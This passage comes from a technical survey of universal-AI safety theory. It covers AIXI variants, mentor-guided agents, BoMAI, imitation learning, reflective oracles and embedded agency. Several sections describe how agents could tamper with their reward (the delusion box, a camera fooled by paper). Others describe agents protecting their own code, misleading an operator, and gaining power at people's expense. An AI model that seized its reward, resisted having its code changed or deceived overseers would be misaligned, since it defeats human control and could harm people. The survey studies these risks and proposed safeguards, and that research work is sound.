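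The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could earn high reward in this way while staying alive. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can, using the same kind of algorithm. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them and the safety guarantee holds for all suitable payoffs. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states, and conclude that the agent's states stay nearly as good as the mentor's. The agent's regret is at most $T+1$ times a total that shrinks to zero, so its regret per step also shrinks to zero.

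This regret compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and followed a separate path. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the regret is $T-1$. Unlike under Mentee's guarantee, a trapped agent can't count as a success here.

How often the agent must ask for help depends on the number of dimensions $n$ needed to describe a situation. Ignoring other factors, the bound on the rate of asking over $T$ steps is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Over a million steps, that is 3% for one dimension, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. With ten dimensions, the bound falls to 10% only after $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues admit that the improvement over constant asking is very slight when $n$ is large, and suggest that examples collected beforehand could help. The agent must also observe the full state and measure distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector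 for unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one.

### What the mentor has to know

These four designs ask for quite different mentors:

| Design | Environments | What the mentor must be like | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | All computable ones | Safe to follow, with a policy in the agent's class | At least the mentor's value in the limit, from wherever the agent then is |
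| Pessimistic agent | A countable class, with limits on time and memory for the safety theorem | The same, and must not cause the disaster itself | The same, and probably never the first to cause a given event |
| Delegative agent | Finitely many, each with finitely many states | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes a best action in every state | Close to the best possible from the start, for a long horizon |
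| Asking for help (2025) | Infinitely many states, fully observed, with local generalisation | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Average reward approaching the mentor's from the start |

The agents behave differently when the mentor has never dared to press the button either. Mentee falls back on its own prior and may press it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never does. Kosoy's agent concludes that the button is fatal. If pressing it would actually bring high reward, the advisor has broken the condition about best actions, and the bound no longer applies. The 2025 agent copies the mentor's routine work. It doesn't use rewards, so nothing in its method would lead it to do better than the mentor.

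A mentor who is sometimes reckless causes problems for all of them. Plaut and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. They would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, as people do after a serious but survivable case of food poisoning, though their model doesn't yet allow for this.

Cohen and colleagues left open whether a guarantee for all computable environments could be stronger than matching a mentor without dooming the agent. Kosoy's bound is stronger than matching a mentor, but it holds only for a finite set of hypotheses and an advisor who already knows which actions are safe.

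## Can a general agent be kept from seizing its own reward?

A mentor can steer an agent away from dangers in its environment, but the reward can also mislead the agent. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (2022) gives the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 indicating how good the world is. An agent watches the box through a camera, and its reward is the number the camera sees. After a thousand steps, everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that reward follows the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward follows the number in front of the camera. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these hypotheses, because the two numbers have always been equal.

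The agent can test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it. Suppose ordinary work keeps the box at 0.6, and the effort of the test lowers it to 0.5 for one step. With a discount of 0.99, the test lowers the agent's discounted average reward by 0.001 if reward follows the box. If reward follows the camera, the agent can keep the paper there and raise that average by 0.4. The test is therefore worthwhile once the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1 in 400.

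The camera hypothesis is also true. One test refutes the other hypothesis, and from then on the agent's best plan is to control the camera's input. Better learning doesn't prevent this failure, because the failure comes from learning how the reward works. Inq and Thompson sampling would reach the same failure without the calculation, because they eventually try everything.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied what happens when an agent like AIXI can rewrite its own inputs. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action consists of an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The box runs that program on every observation before the agent receives it, though at first the program leaves observations unchanged.

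A reward-maximising agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be its probability that such a box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if every world without a box gives full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

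For $\bar r=0.6$, that means when it is about 71% sure.

Ring and Orseau then replaced the reward with other objectives. One agent has a goal that it recognises from its observations and prefers to reach early. If real success takes 20 steps and the box can display success in one, a 1 in 500,000 chance that the box exists is enough to make the agent try to use it. Another agent aims to predict its observations correctly, so it programs the box to show something predictable. Both agents stop observing the real world when they do this, whereas the reward maximiser can fake its reward and still observe everything else. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because the box can't teach it anything about the world outside.

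A deluded agent may not be harmless, because it may still act to protect its own code. Ring and Orseau considered worlds that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. The original agent gets a reward of 1 for as long as its code survives, so the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems, and this one covers a special case, though they expect it to hold more widely.

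### From a test to a catastrophe

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) used the ambiguity to make an argument about advanced agents in general. In their terms, an agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

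The argument relies on six assumptions, which come to roughly this:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows when an experiment is worth its cost.
3. It has no strong built-in conviction that reward follows the box and not the camera.
4. It can test the difference without risking much reward.
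5. Its actions allow it, in principle, to gain enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats people when it competes with them.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that interferes with its reward. The last two lead to disaster, because the agent can always use more energy to lower the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera, and people need some of that energy to grow food. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising reward wherever it is feasible.

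Critics argue that training a system with reward need not make it want reward. A monk may understand that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it because he cares about something else. Training might similarly produce a system that understands where its reward comes from but doesn't pursue it. Cohen replies that a system which does well across many unfamiliar tasks must work out what is rewarded in each and then pursue that, whatever its deeper motive. This doesn't fully answer the critics, since a system that wanted to win games honestly would also do well until it got a chance to cheat. The critics' objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises expected reward by definition.

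Designers can more easily change assumptions 3 and 4. In the example, suppose they catch half of all tampering attempts and respond by cutting off reward forever. Tampering is then worth 0.5 even if reward follows the camera, which is less than the 0.6 from honest work, so the agent never runs the test. If they catch only a tenth, the test is worth running once the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about one in six. The deterrent therefore weakens as the agent gets better at avoiding detection. Changing assumption 3 means giving the agent a prior that favours the right hypothesis, which one repair tries to do.

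### A sealed room and a short memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and types in observations and rewards. BoMAI acts in episodes of fixed length and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, and the reward for every remaining step is 0.

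Suppose BoMAI persuades the operator to leave at step 40 of 100 and do something for it outside. It loses the rewards of the last 60 steps, and the rewards of the first 40 are fixed before anything happens outside, so it gains no reward from power in the outside world.

BoMAI plans with the single most probable world-model instead of a mixture. Like Mentee, it hands control to a human mentor when it expects to learn from watching, but it does so for whole episodes at a time. Under similar assumptions, its reward per episode is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

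Cohen and colleagues noticed a gap in their own sealed-room design. BoMAI might hypothesize that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that someone outside could still change that number after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the intended one, which is the same problem as in the example of the box and the camera.

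BoMAI uses a prior that penalises memory. A world-model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ cells during one, and its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$ for some β between 0 and 1. Since nothing outside can affect the room during an episode, an accurate model can wait until the episode ends to update the state of the outside world. A model in which this episode's rewards depend on what BoMAI causes outside has to track the room and the outside world at the same time. If that takes 20 more cells, β = ½ cuts the model's weight by a factor of about a million.

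Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Their theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI's world-model is always benign})=1$$

The proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during episodes than the true environment does. With a small enough β, BoMAI probably stops using models that need more memory than the true environment. Its model also becomes accurate, and under the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true environment must be benign.

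The argument depends mainly on this assumption, and the evidence for it is weak. Cohen and colleagues found that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simple tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that larger systems need larger models, but it provides little evidence about models of a room and the world around it. A smaller β, which penalizes memory more severely, also lowers the starting weight of the true environment relative to simpler but wrong models, because the true environment needs memory too.

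The theorem also doesn't cover the time before BoMAI's model becomes benign. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal reasons to expect good behaviour until then. An unambitious agent may still mislead its operator, because it earns reward for convincing solutions even if they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe kind of failure that people can fix by trial and error. For example, the operator could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal.

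### Utility in place of reward

Designers might keep an agent from seizing its reward signal by removing the signal and specifying directly what the agent should value. Wyeth and Hutter worked out the mathematics of this approach for AIXI. Their agent has a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each complete history, and it maximises the expected value of $u$ under its usual mixture, so the environment no longer has to supply rewards.

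The utility function has to be continuous, which means that events in the distant future can change its value only slightly. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent that doesn't discount can collect a growing reward only once, it always gains by waiting one more step.

Continuity does not stop tampering. A history contains only the agent's actions and observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which valued certain observations, used the delusion box as readily as the reward maximiser did. A utility function over histories could penalise actions that tamper with the inputs, but only if the designer can describe those actions in advance.

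Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's utility function over its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that values its owner's health would then gain nothing by programming a delusion box to show a healthy owner, since it would know that the picture was false. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model, but points out that agents with bad models have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. The proposal is also difficult to apply to AIXI, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that output percepts, and nothing in such a program marks which part represents the owner.

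General utility functions also force a choice between the two readings of the probability that goes missing when programs in AIXI's mixture fall silent. If the missing probability means death, the designer must say how good each finite life is. If it means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter treat the mixture as a whole set of probability distributions, one for every way of sharing out the missing part. They then take the worst case:

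$$V=\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

where $p$ ranges over that set.

In one example, a safe action pays 1 and a risky one pays 2. If the agent treats silence as death, the safe action is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3, so it chooses the safe action. But if the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst that can follow a silence is a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses the risky action instead.

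The choice can reverse when rewards are negative. Suppose they range from −1 to 0 and ordinary life brings −0.5 per step. An agent that equates silence with death will seek silence, because death stops the losses. Jarryd Martin and colleagues studied such suicidal agents in 2016. An agent that assumes the worst expects −1 per step after a silence, so it avoids silence.

| Possible rewards | After silence, read as death | After silence, read as ignorance | Effect of the second reading |
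|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 per step | 0 per step | None |
| 1 or 2 | 0 per step | 1 per step | Agent risks silence more readily |
| −1 to 0 | 0 per step | −1 per step | Agent avoids silence |

Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a better rule for handling it may exist.

### Copying someone who would not do it

An agent that only imitates a trusted person has no reward to seize. It still has to learn how that person acts, and one mistake can lead it into situations the person would never have faced. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for this problem in environments that never restart.

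Their imitator has a prior over policies that the demonstrator might be following. It keeps the most probable ones, dropping any policy whose weight is less than a fraction α of the total weight of the policies at least as probable as it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining policy gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator. For example, if one policy goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and another goes left with 0.4 and right with 0.6, the imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with 0.3 and asks with 0.3. The idea comes from the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter, which judges plans by their worst case.

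In a small simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agent whose three clients each wanted restaurants chosen in a particular random pattern and would leave if the pattern was clearly wrong. The imitator considered about half a million possible policies. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which included a request, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

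The theorem needs the demonstrator's true policy to be among the hypotheses. If that policy starts with weight $w$, it always stays in the imitator's set with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The chance of asking, $\theta_t$, also dies out:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, $w$ = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the right side is about $5\times10^{19}$, so the bound would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any real task lasts. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $w$ disappointing and suggest raising $w$ by letting the demonstrator act alone first.

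They also proved that events which are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. With the numbers above, this bound is informative only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below 1 in $10^{1{,}500{,}000}$. The useful case is an action that the demonstrator would never take. If the true policy is still in the set, the lowest probability for that action is zero, so the imitator never takes it on its own.

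### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

A pure imitator does about as well as the person it copies. To do better, developers of language models first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the original predictor. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each action is under the new policy than under the predictor. If the new policy always takes an action that the predictor would take one time in 1,000, the divergence is about 10 bits.

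Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that this restrains an advanced optimiser much less than one might expect if the predictor is an ideal Bayesian imitator. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, the imitator also considers one that is identical until some event that has never happened, and from then on maximises reward. If the change takes 200 extra bits of code, the altered hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-200}$ times the weight of the original, because both have predicted the past equally well. (The dogmatic prior relies on the same kind of construction.)

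An optimiser can wait for the event and then follow the altered hypothesis. The switch uses at most about 200 bits of its allowance, and only once, however long the optimiser then acts. At 0.001 bits per step, the allowance reaches 200 bits after 200,000 steps. Even if the demonstrator would never seize a reward, the imitator cannot rule out that they would, because it has never seen them in that situation.

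More training data barely helps. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so the optimiser has to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an openly available language model. It played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from establishing the silence, and maintaining it added little. A limit of 10 nats allows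 behaviour that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations, yet the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains such a teacher. Another language model preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat one in 89% of comparisons.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and probably earned the most reward, but the theorem requires the behavior to be simple because it is optimal, and silence was simple for other reasons. The model was also far too weak to seize its own reward.

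Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator from 2021 instead. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, as long as the demonstrator's true policy is among those it considers. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator, and the agent still cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do. However, the agent must sometimes ask for help and may achieve less than an unrestricted optimiser could. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

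### A predictor with nothing to gain

Yoshua Bengio and others would go further and remove the agent from the core of the system. Their Scientist AI estimates the probability that statements are true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires its training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that the training objective depends on a fixed set of data and a prior, and never on what happens after someone uses a prediction. The predictor receives no reward from the world, so it has no reward signal to seize.

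The data must be prepared so that the predictor doesn't adopt human goals by imitation. For example, a company's claim that its product is safe is recorded only as a claim the company made, which leaves open whether the product is safe. Bengio and colleagues specify what this preparation must achieve but don't yet provide an algorithm for it.

The predictor can then check the actions of other programs. Suppose the chance of some harm is 1 in 10,000 if the system does nothing and 1 in 100 if it acts. Acting raises the log-odds of harm by 4.6, and the system declines to act if the increase exceeds a chosen threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with other, partly independent controls.

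Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible predictors and that training doesn't favour them. They expect dangerous predictors to be rare because a serious disaster would require the predictor to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. If a dangerous plan had to pass 20 checks and each had an independent 5% chance of missing the danger, the plan would get through about once in $10^{26}$ attempts. Mistakes that share a cause, such as a gap in the data, would not be independent, and the theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes. The theorem also defines safety relative to the ideal Bayesian posterior, so it offers no protection if that posterior is itself misleading, as it would be if simulated reasoners could influence the prior.

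Separate code does any planning the system needs. People can inspect this code, and the predictor can block its plans. If the code searches hard for high-reward plans that pass the predictor's check, it will tend to find plans whose danger the predictor underestimates, much as the optimiser in the 2024 paper exploited what the imitator could not rule out.

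## Can AIXI be placed inside the world it models?

AIXI and most related agents interact with their environment only through actions and percepts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to a man named Alexei playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. A robot's computer, however, is part of the robot's environment, so other things there can heat it, break it, copy it or read its memory.

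### The anvil

LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* traces the objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment theory. His colleague Rob Bensinger developed it further. Their best-known example is a robot that drops an anvil on its head because it doesn't connect its head with its ability to act. No physical device can compute AIXI, so the robot in the example would have to run an approximation, such as AIXItl.

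Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes actions as input and returns percepts, so AIXI has no hypothesis in which it stops choosing its actions. Suppose AIXI runs on a computer in a robot's head, and the robot's camera is on a shelf. If something crushes the head, a hypothesis that simulates physics well will predict that the camera shows the crushed head. But the hypothesis takes the motor signal from AIXI's next action, not from the crushed computer, so it also predicts that the arm will keep moving as AIXI chooses.

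Defenders of AIXI reply that it can avoid anvils without a model of itself. Its hypothesis class also includes programs in which, once the robot's head is crushed, its actions have no effect and the reward stays at 0. For making decisions, considering these programs works as well as knowing that the anvil is fatal. If the robot expects a reward of 0.5 from leaving the anvil alone and 0.6 from dropping it without harm, it will leave it alone once it gives the fatal hypothesis a probability above one in six.

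Smaller injuries could raise that probability. Designers can make damage lower the reward, and a robot whose motor failed after a knock has some evidence that knocks can damage it. It can't learn from a fatal injury, though, because that happens only once. As with other traps, the outcome depends on the prior, and nobody has proved that AIXI would drop the anvil on itself.

Wyeth discusses a harder case, which Samuel Alexander suggested. A robot run by AIXI cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer, causing moves it did not choose. If AIXI's history contains the moves it chose, the errors look like a property of those rooms, and AIXI can learn to stay out. If the history contains the moves the robot actually made, AIXI treats them as its own choices and goes back in, planning to choose better moves. Wyeth and Hutter's repair, "hardened AIXI",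 recalculates at every step what it would have chosen in the past and attributes any difference from the recorded moves to the environment.

### Games against an agent that others can inspect

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, designed games to make the failure precise. In one, a robot carries cargo worth $1 and a trader carries cargo worth $100. The trader is willing to swap but can't simulate the robot's enormous program to find out whether the robot will keep its side of the bargain. So it looks at the first eight registers of the robot's computer and trades only if they contain a short program that will drop the cargo and do nothing else that turn.

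AIXItl can write only to the register that controls the robot's body, so it never gets the $100, no matter how high its time and length limits are or how often the game repeats. A short program written by hand wins every time. Even AIXI would lose if the game's world allowed uncomputable machines.

Another game tests whether the agent can stop thinking. The agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. AIXItl runs a huge number of programs before every action, so it may heat up and lose everything even if it tries to take only one prize.

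Several people objected that the handwritten program wins the first game because its author knew the rules, while an agent free to rewrite its own code would probably break that code before learning them. AIXItl could also win if a larger program saved a backup of it, ran whatever code it proposed on the whole machine, and then restored it from the backup. AIXItl could then fill the eight registers as the trader requires. However, it would not know that it depended on the backup, so it would have no reason to protect the backup.

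Wyeth thinks the thermometer game is a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware runs, it can learn that some of them lead to heat and lost prizes. If it has no such control, the game is unfair, although the approximation could still learn to predict that it will overheat.

Soares's conclusion holds despite these replies because it is modest. Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl with other programs that affect the world only through their actions. If others can also react to an agent's code or temperature, AIXItl is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as simpler programs. Soares still considers AIXI a useful model, but unsuitable for studying agents that modify themselves.

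### Predicting actions along with percepts

The simplest way to put AIXI into its own world model is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the entire history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They note that researchers have usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

Joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

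$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

In standard AIXI, only percepts change the hypotheses' weights, but here the agent's own actions change them too. If one hypothesis gave the latest action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the weight of the first relative to the second increases ninefold, and everything the first implies about the rest of the world becomes more probable.

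Joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximising over an uncomputable mixture, so the actions need not follow any pattern in its class of hypotheses, and the usual convergence theorems for learning don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

They then consider one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never becomes permanently confident of the correct reward, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards goes to zero. AIXI's usual mixture always assigns that series at least the prior weight of this environment, so it learns the rule whatever the actions.

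Part of the trouble comes from the programs that stop producing output, which can leave the predicted probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than one. Normalising rescales them to add up to one, so 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. With normalisation, joint AIXI's mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment in the class, for any sequence of actions, as long as the interaction never ends. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for random environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think this unlikely.

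These theorems leave open whether joint AIXI fails, since the harmful action sequences are uncomputable and joint AIXI might never choose one. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that Hutter had good reason in 2000 to treat actions as inputs, because it is hard to prove anything about the alternative. They are also unconvinced by a more radical model from Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. The model seems to cover every problem of this kind, but it assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

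### Two AIXIs cannot model each other

Other agents cause a problem even if AIXI's own hardware is perfectly safe. No environment in AIXI's class can contain another AIXI, so when two interact, neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this kind of problem in game theory in 1993. They required each player to assign positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use, a condition called a grain of truth. If Bayes-optimal players meet this condition and repeat a game forever, their play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

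*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how fragile the condition is. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a given round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect. This strategy has the same form, so each player's best strategy is among those the other considers possible.

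If the players also consider tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply to the larger set of strategies is no longer in the set. This is typical, because a Bayes-optimal agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers possible. For more than twenty years, researchers knew only small classes that satisfied the condition.

### An oracle that may answer at random

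In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that know each other's code. If each simulates the other before choosing, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither program ever finishes.

A halting oracle doesn't help, because it only answers questions about ordinary programs, not programs that use a halting oracle. An oracle for those programs seems to lead to a contradiction, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite.

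Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by allowing some answers to be random. A query consists of a program $M$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. For programs that always halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle $O$ must satisfy

$$P(M^O=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M^O=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

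where $M^O$ is the program running with access to the oracle. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer 0 or 1 at random. The contrary program can ask whether it outputs 1 with a probability above ½, and then output the opposite of the answer. The oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and both conditions hold.

A player can choose its best action with a single query. Let $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ be the expected payoffs of its two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

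$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

This exceeds ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The player asks the oracle about $E$ with $p=½$ and takes the action the oracle returns.

For matching pennies, let action 1 be heads and a win be worth 1. If the first player shows heads with probability $x$ and the second with probability $y$, the formula gives $y$ for the first player's program and $1-x$ for the second's.

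1. If $y$ were above ½, the oracle would tell the first player to show heads every time, so $x$ would be 1.
2. The second player's program would then output 1 with probability 0, so the second player would always show tails and $y$ would be 0. This contradicts the assumption.
3. If $y$ were below ½, the first player would always show tails. The second would then always show heads, which is a contradiction too.
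4. So $y$ must be ½. In the same way, $x$ must be ½.

Both players toss a fair coin, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. They also proved the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one they play.

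### AIXI with a reflective oracle

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses these oracles to build a predictor and an agent that can model others as powerful as themselves. Each hypothesis is a program with access to the oracle. The predictor is also such a program, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain it.

Some of the programs never halt, so their output probabilities may not add up to one. Suppose a program outputs 0 with probability 0.5, outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. A binary search finds the number it uses by querying the oracle about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on. The oracle thus turns every hypothesis into a proper probability measure.

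One such environment always outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely. An ordinary deterministic predictor would be wrong there every time. With a reflective oracle, the only consistent solution is for the predictor to give each bit a probability of ½ and for the environment to behave like a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues report that their predictor converges to perfect predictions in every environment that a program with the oracle can compute, including this one. (A perfect prediction here means the right probability, not the right bit.)

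Leike and colleagues showed that the oracle can also be limit computable. Their algorithm lists all queries and builds a table of answers in stages. The table at stage $k$ covers the first $k$ queries and rounds the probability of each answer to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The algorithm runs the programs in those queries for at most $k$ steps and checks whether their outputs contradict the table. If they don't, it extends the table by one query. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Every answer eventually settles because each stage has only finitely many possible tables, but nobody can tell when an answer has settled.

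The oracle cannot be used to solve the halting problem, because its random answers hide too much information. But it does help when two actions have exactly the same value, a tie that can prevent a program from settling on an exactly optimal action. The oracle may return either one. An agent with the oracle can therefore be both exactly Bayes-optimal for its class and limit computable, as long as only its action probabilities have to converge, not its choice of a fixed action. Existing proofs of limit computability for standard AIXI cover only nearly optimal actions.

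Leike and colleagues proved that the class of environments computable with the oracle contains its own Bayesian mixture, and that the Bayes-optimal policy for this mixture is also computable with the oracle. The class therefore includes environments that contain other Bayes-optimal agents of the same kind, so it satisfies the grain of truth condition.

### When the players learn an equilibrium

Having a grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show this with a dogmatic prior, under which a player expects endless punishment for leaving a given policy. In their example, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds. It could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads, but it never tries because its prior leads it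 to expect punishment for switching.

Agents that use Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random and act on it, which makes them explore enough to avoid this. Leike and colleagues proved that these agents converge to approximate equilibria in every computable game, even if they start without knowing that other players exist. For any tolerance ε, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best reply goes to one. This result covers only situations that arise in play, so the players' policies can remain far from optimal in situations they never meet.

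The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied directly to Bayes-optimal players in a known game, but it didn't work out the proof. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor gave the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They constructed a mixture over all strategies computable with the oracle and showed that the mixture belongs to the same class. Players who use this mixture as their prior eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game, without needing to know that their opponents are Bayesian. Wyeth et al. also extended the oracle to more than two possible outputs so that it can handle larger sets of actions and percepts.

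In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. A Bayes-optimal player never needs to randomise, but the oracle answers at random when two actions are tied, which makes the players' choices random.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such exact ties are too fragile to rely on. With a small random number added to each payoff, two actions almost never have exactly the same value. Players then stop randomising, and either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. The 2025 reply is that the class of games is countable, so it excludes disturbances by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also assigns the missing probability of programs that never halt, and this can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

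Wyeth and colleagues call it a critical assumption that all players use the same oracle, and they find this hard to justify when the players are people. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

### Playing against a copy

With a reflective oracle, AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predicts its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. Like joint AIXI, the agent updates its beliefs about universes on both its actions and its percepts. Reflective oracles provide a class of universes that contains the true one, so the predictions converge.

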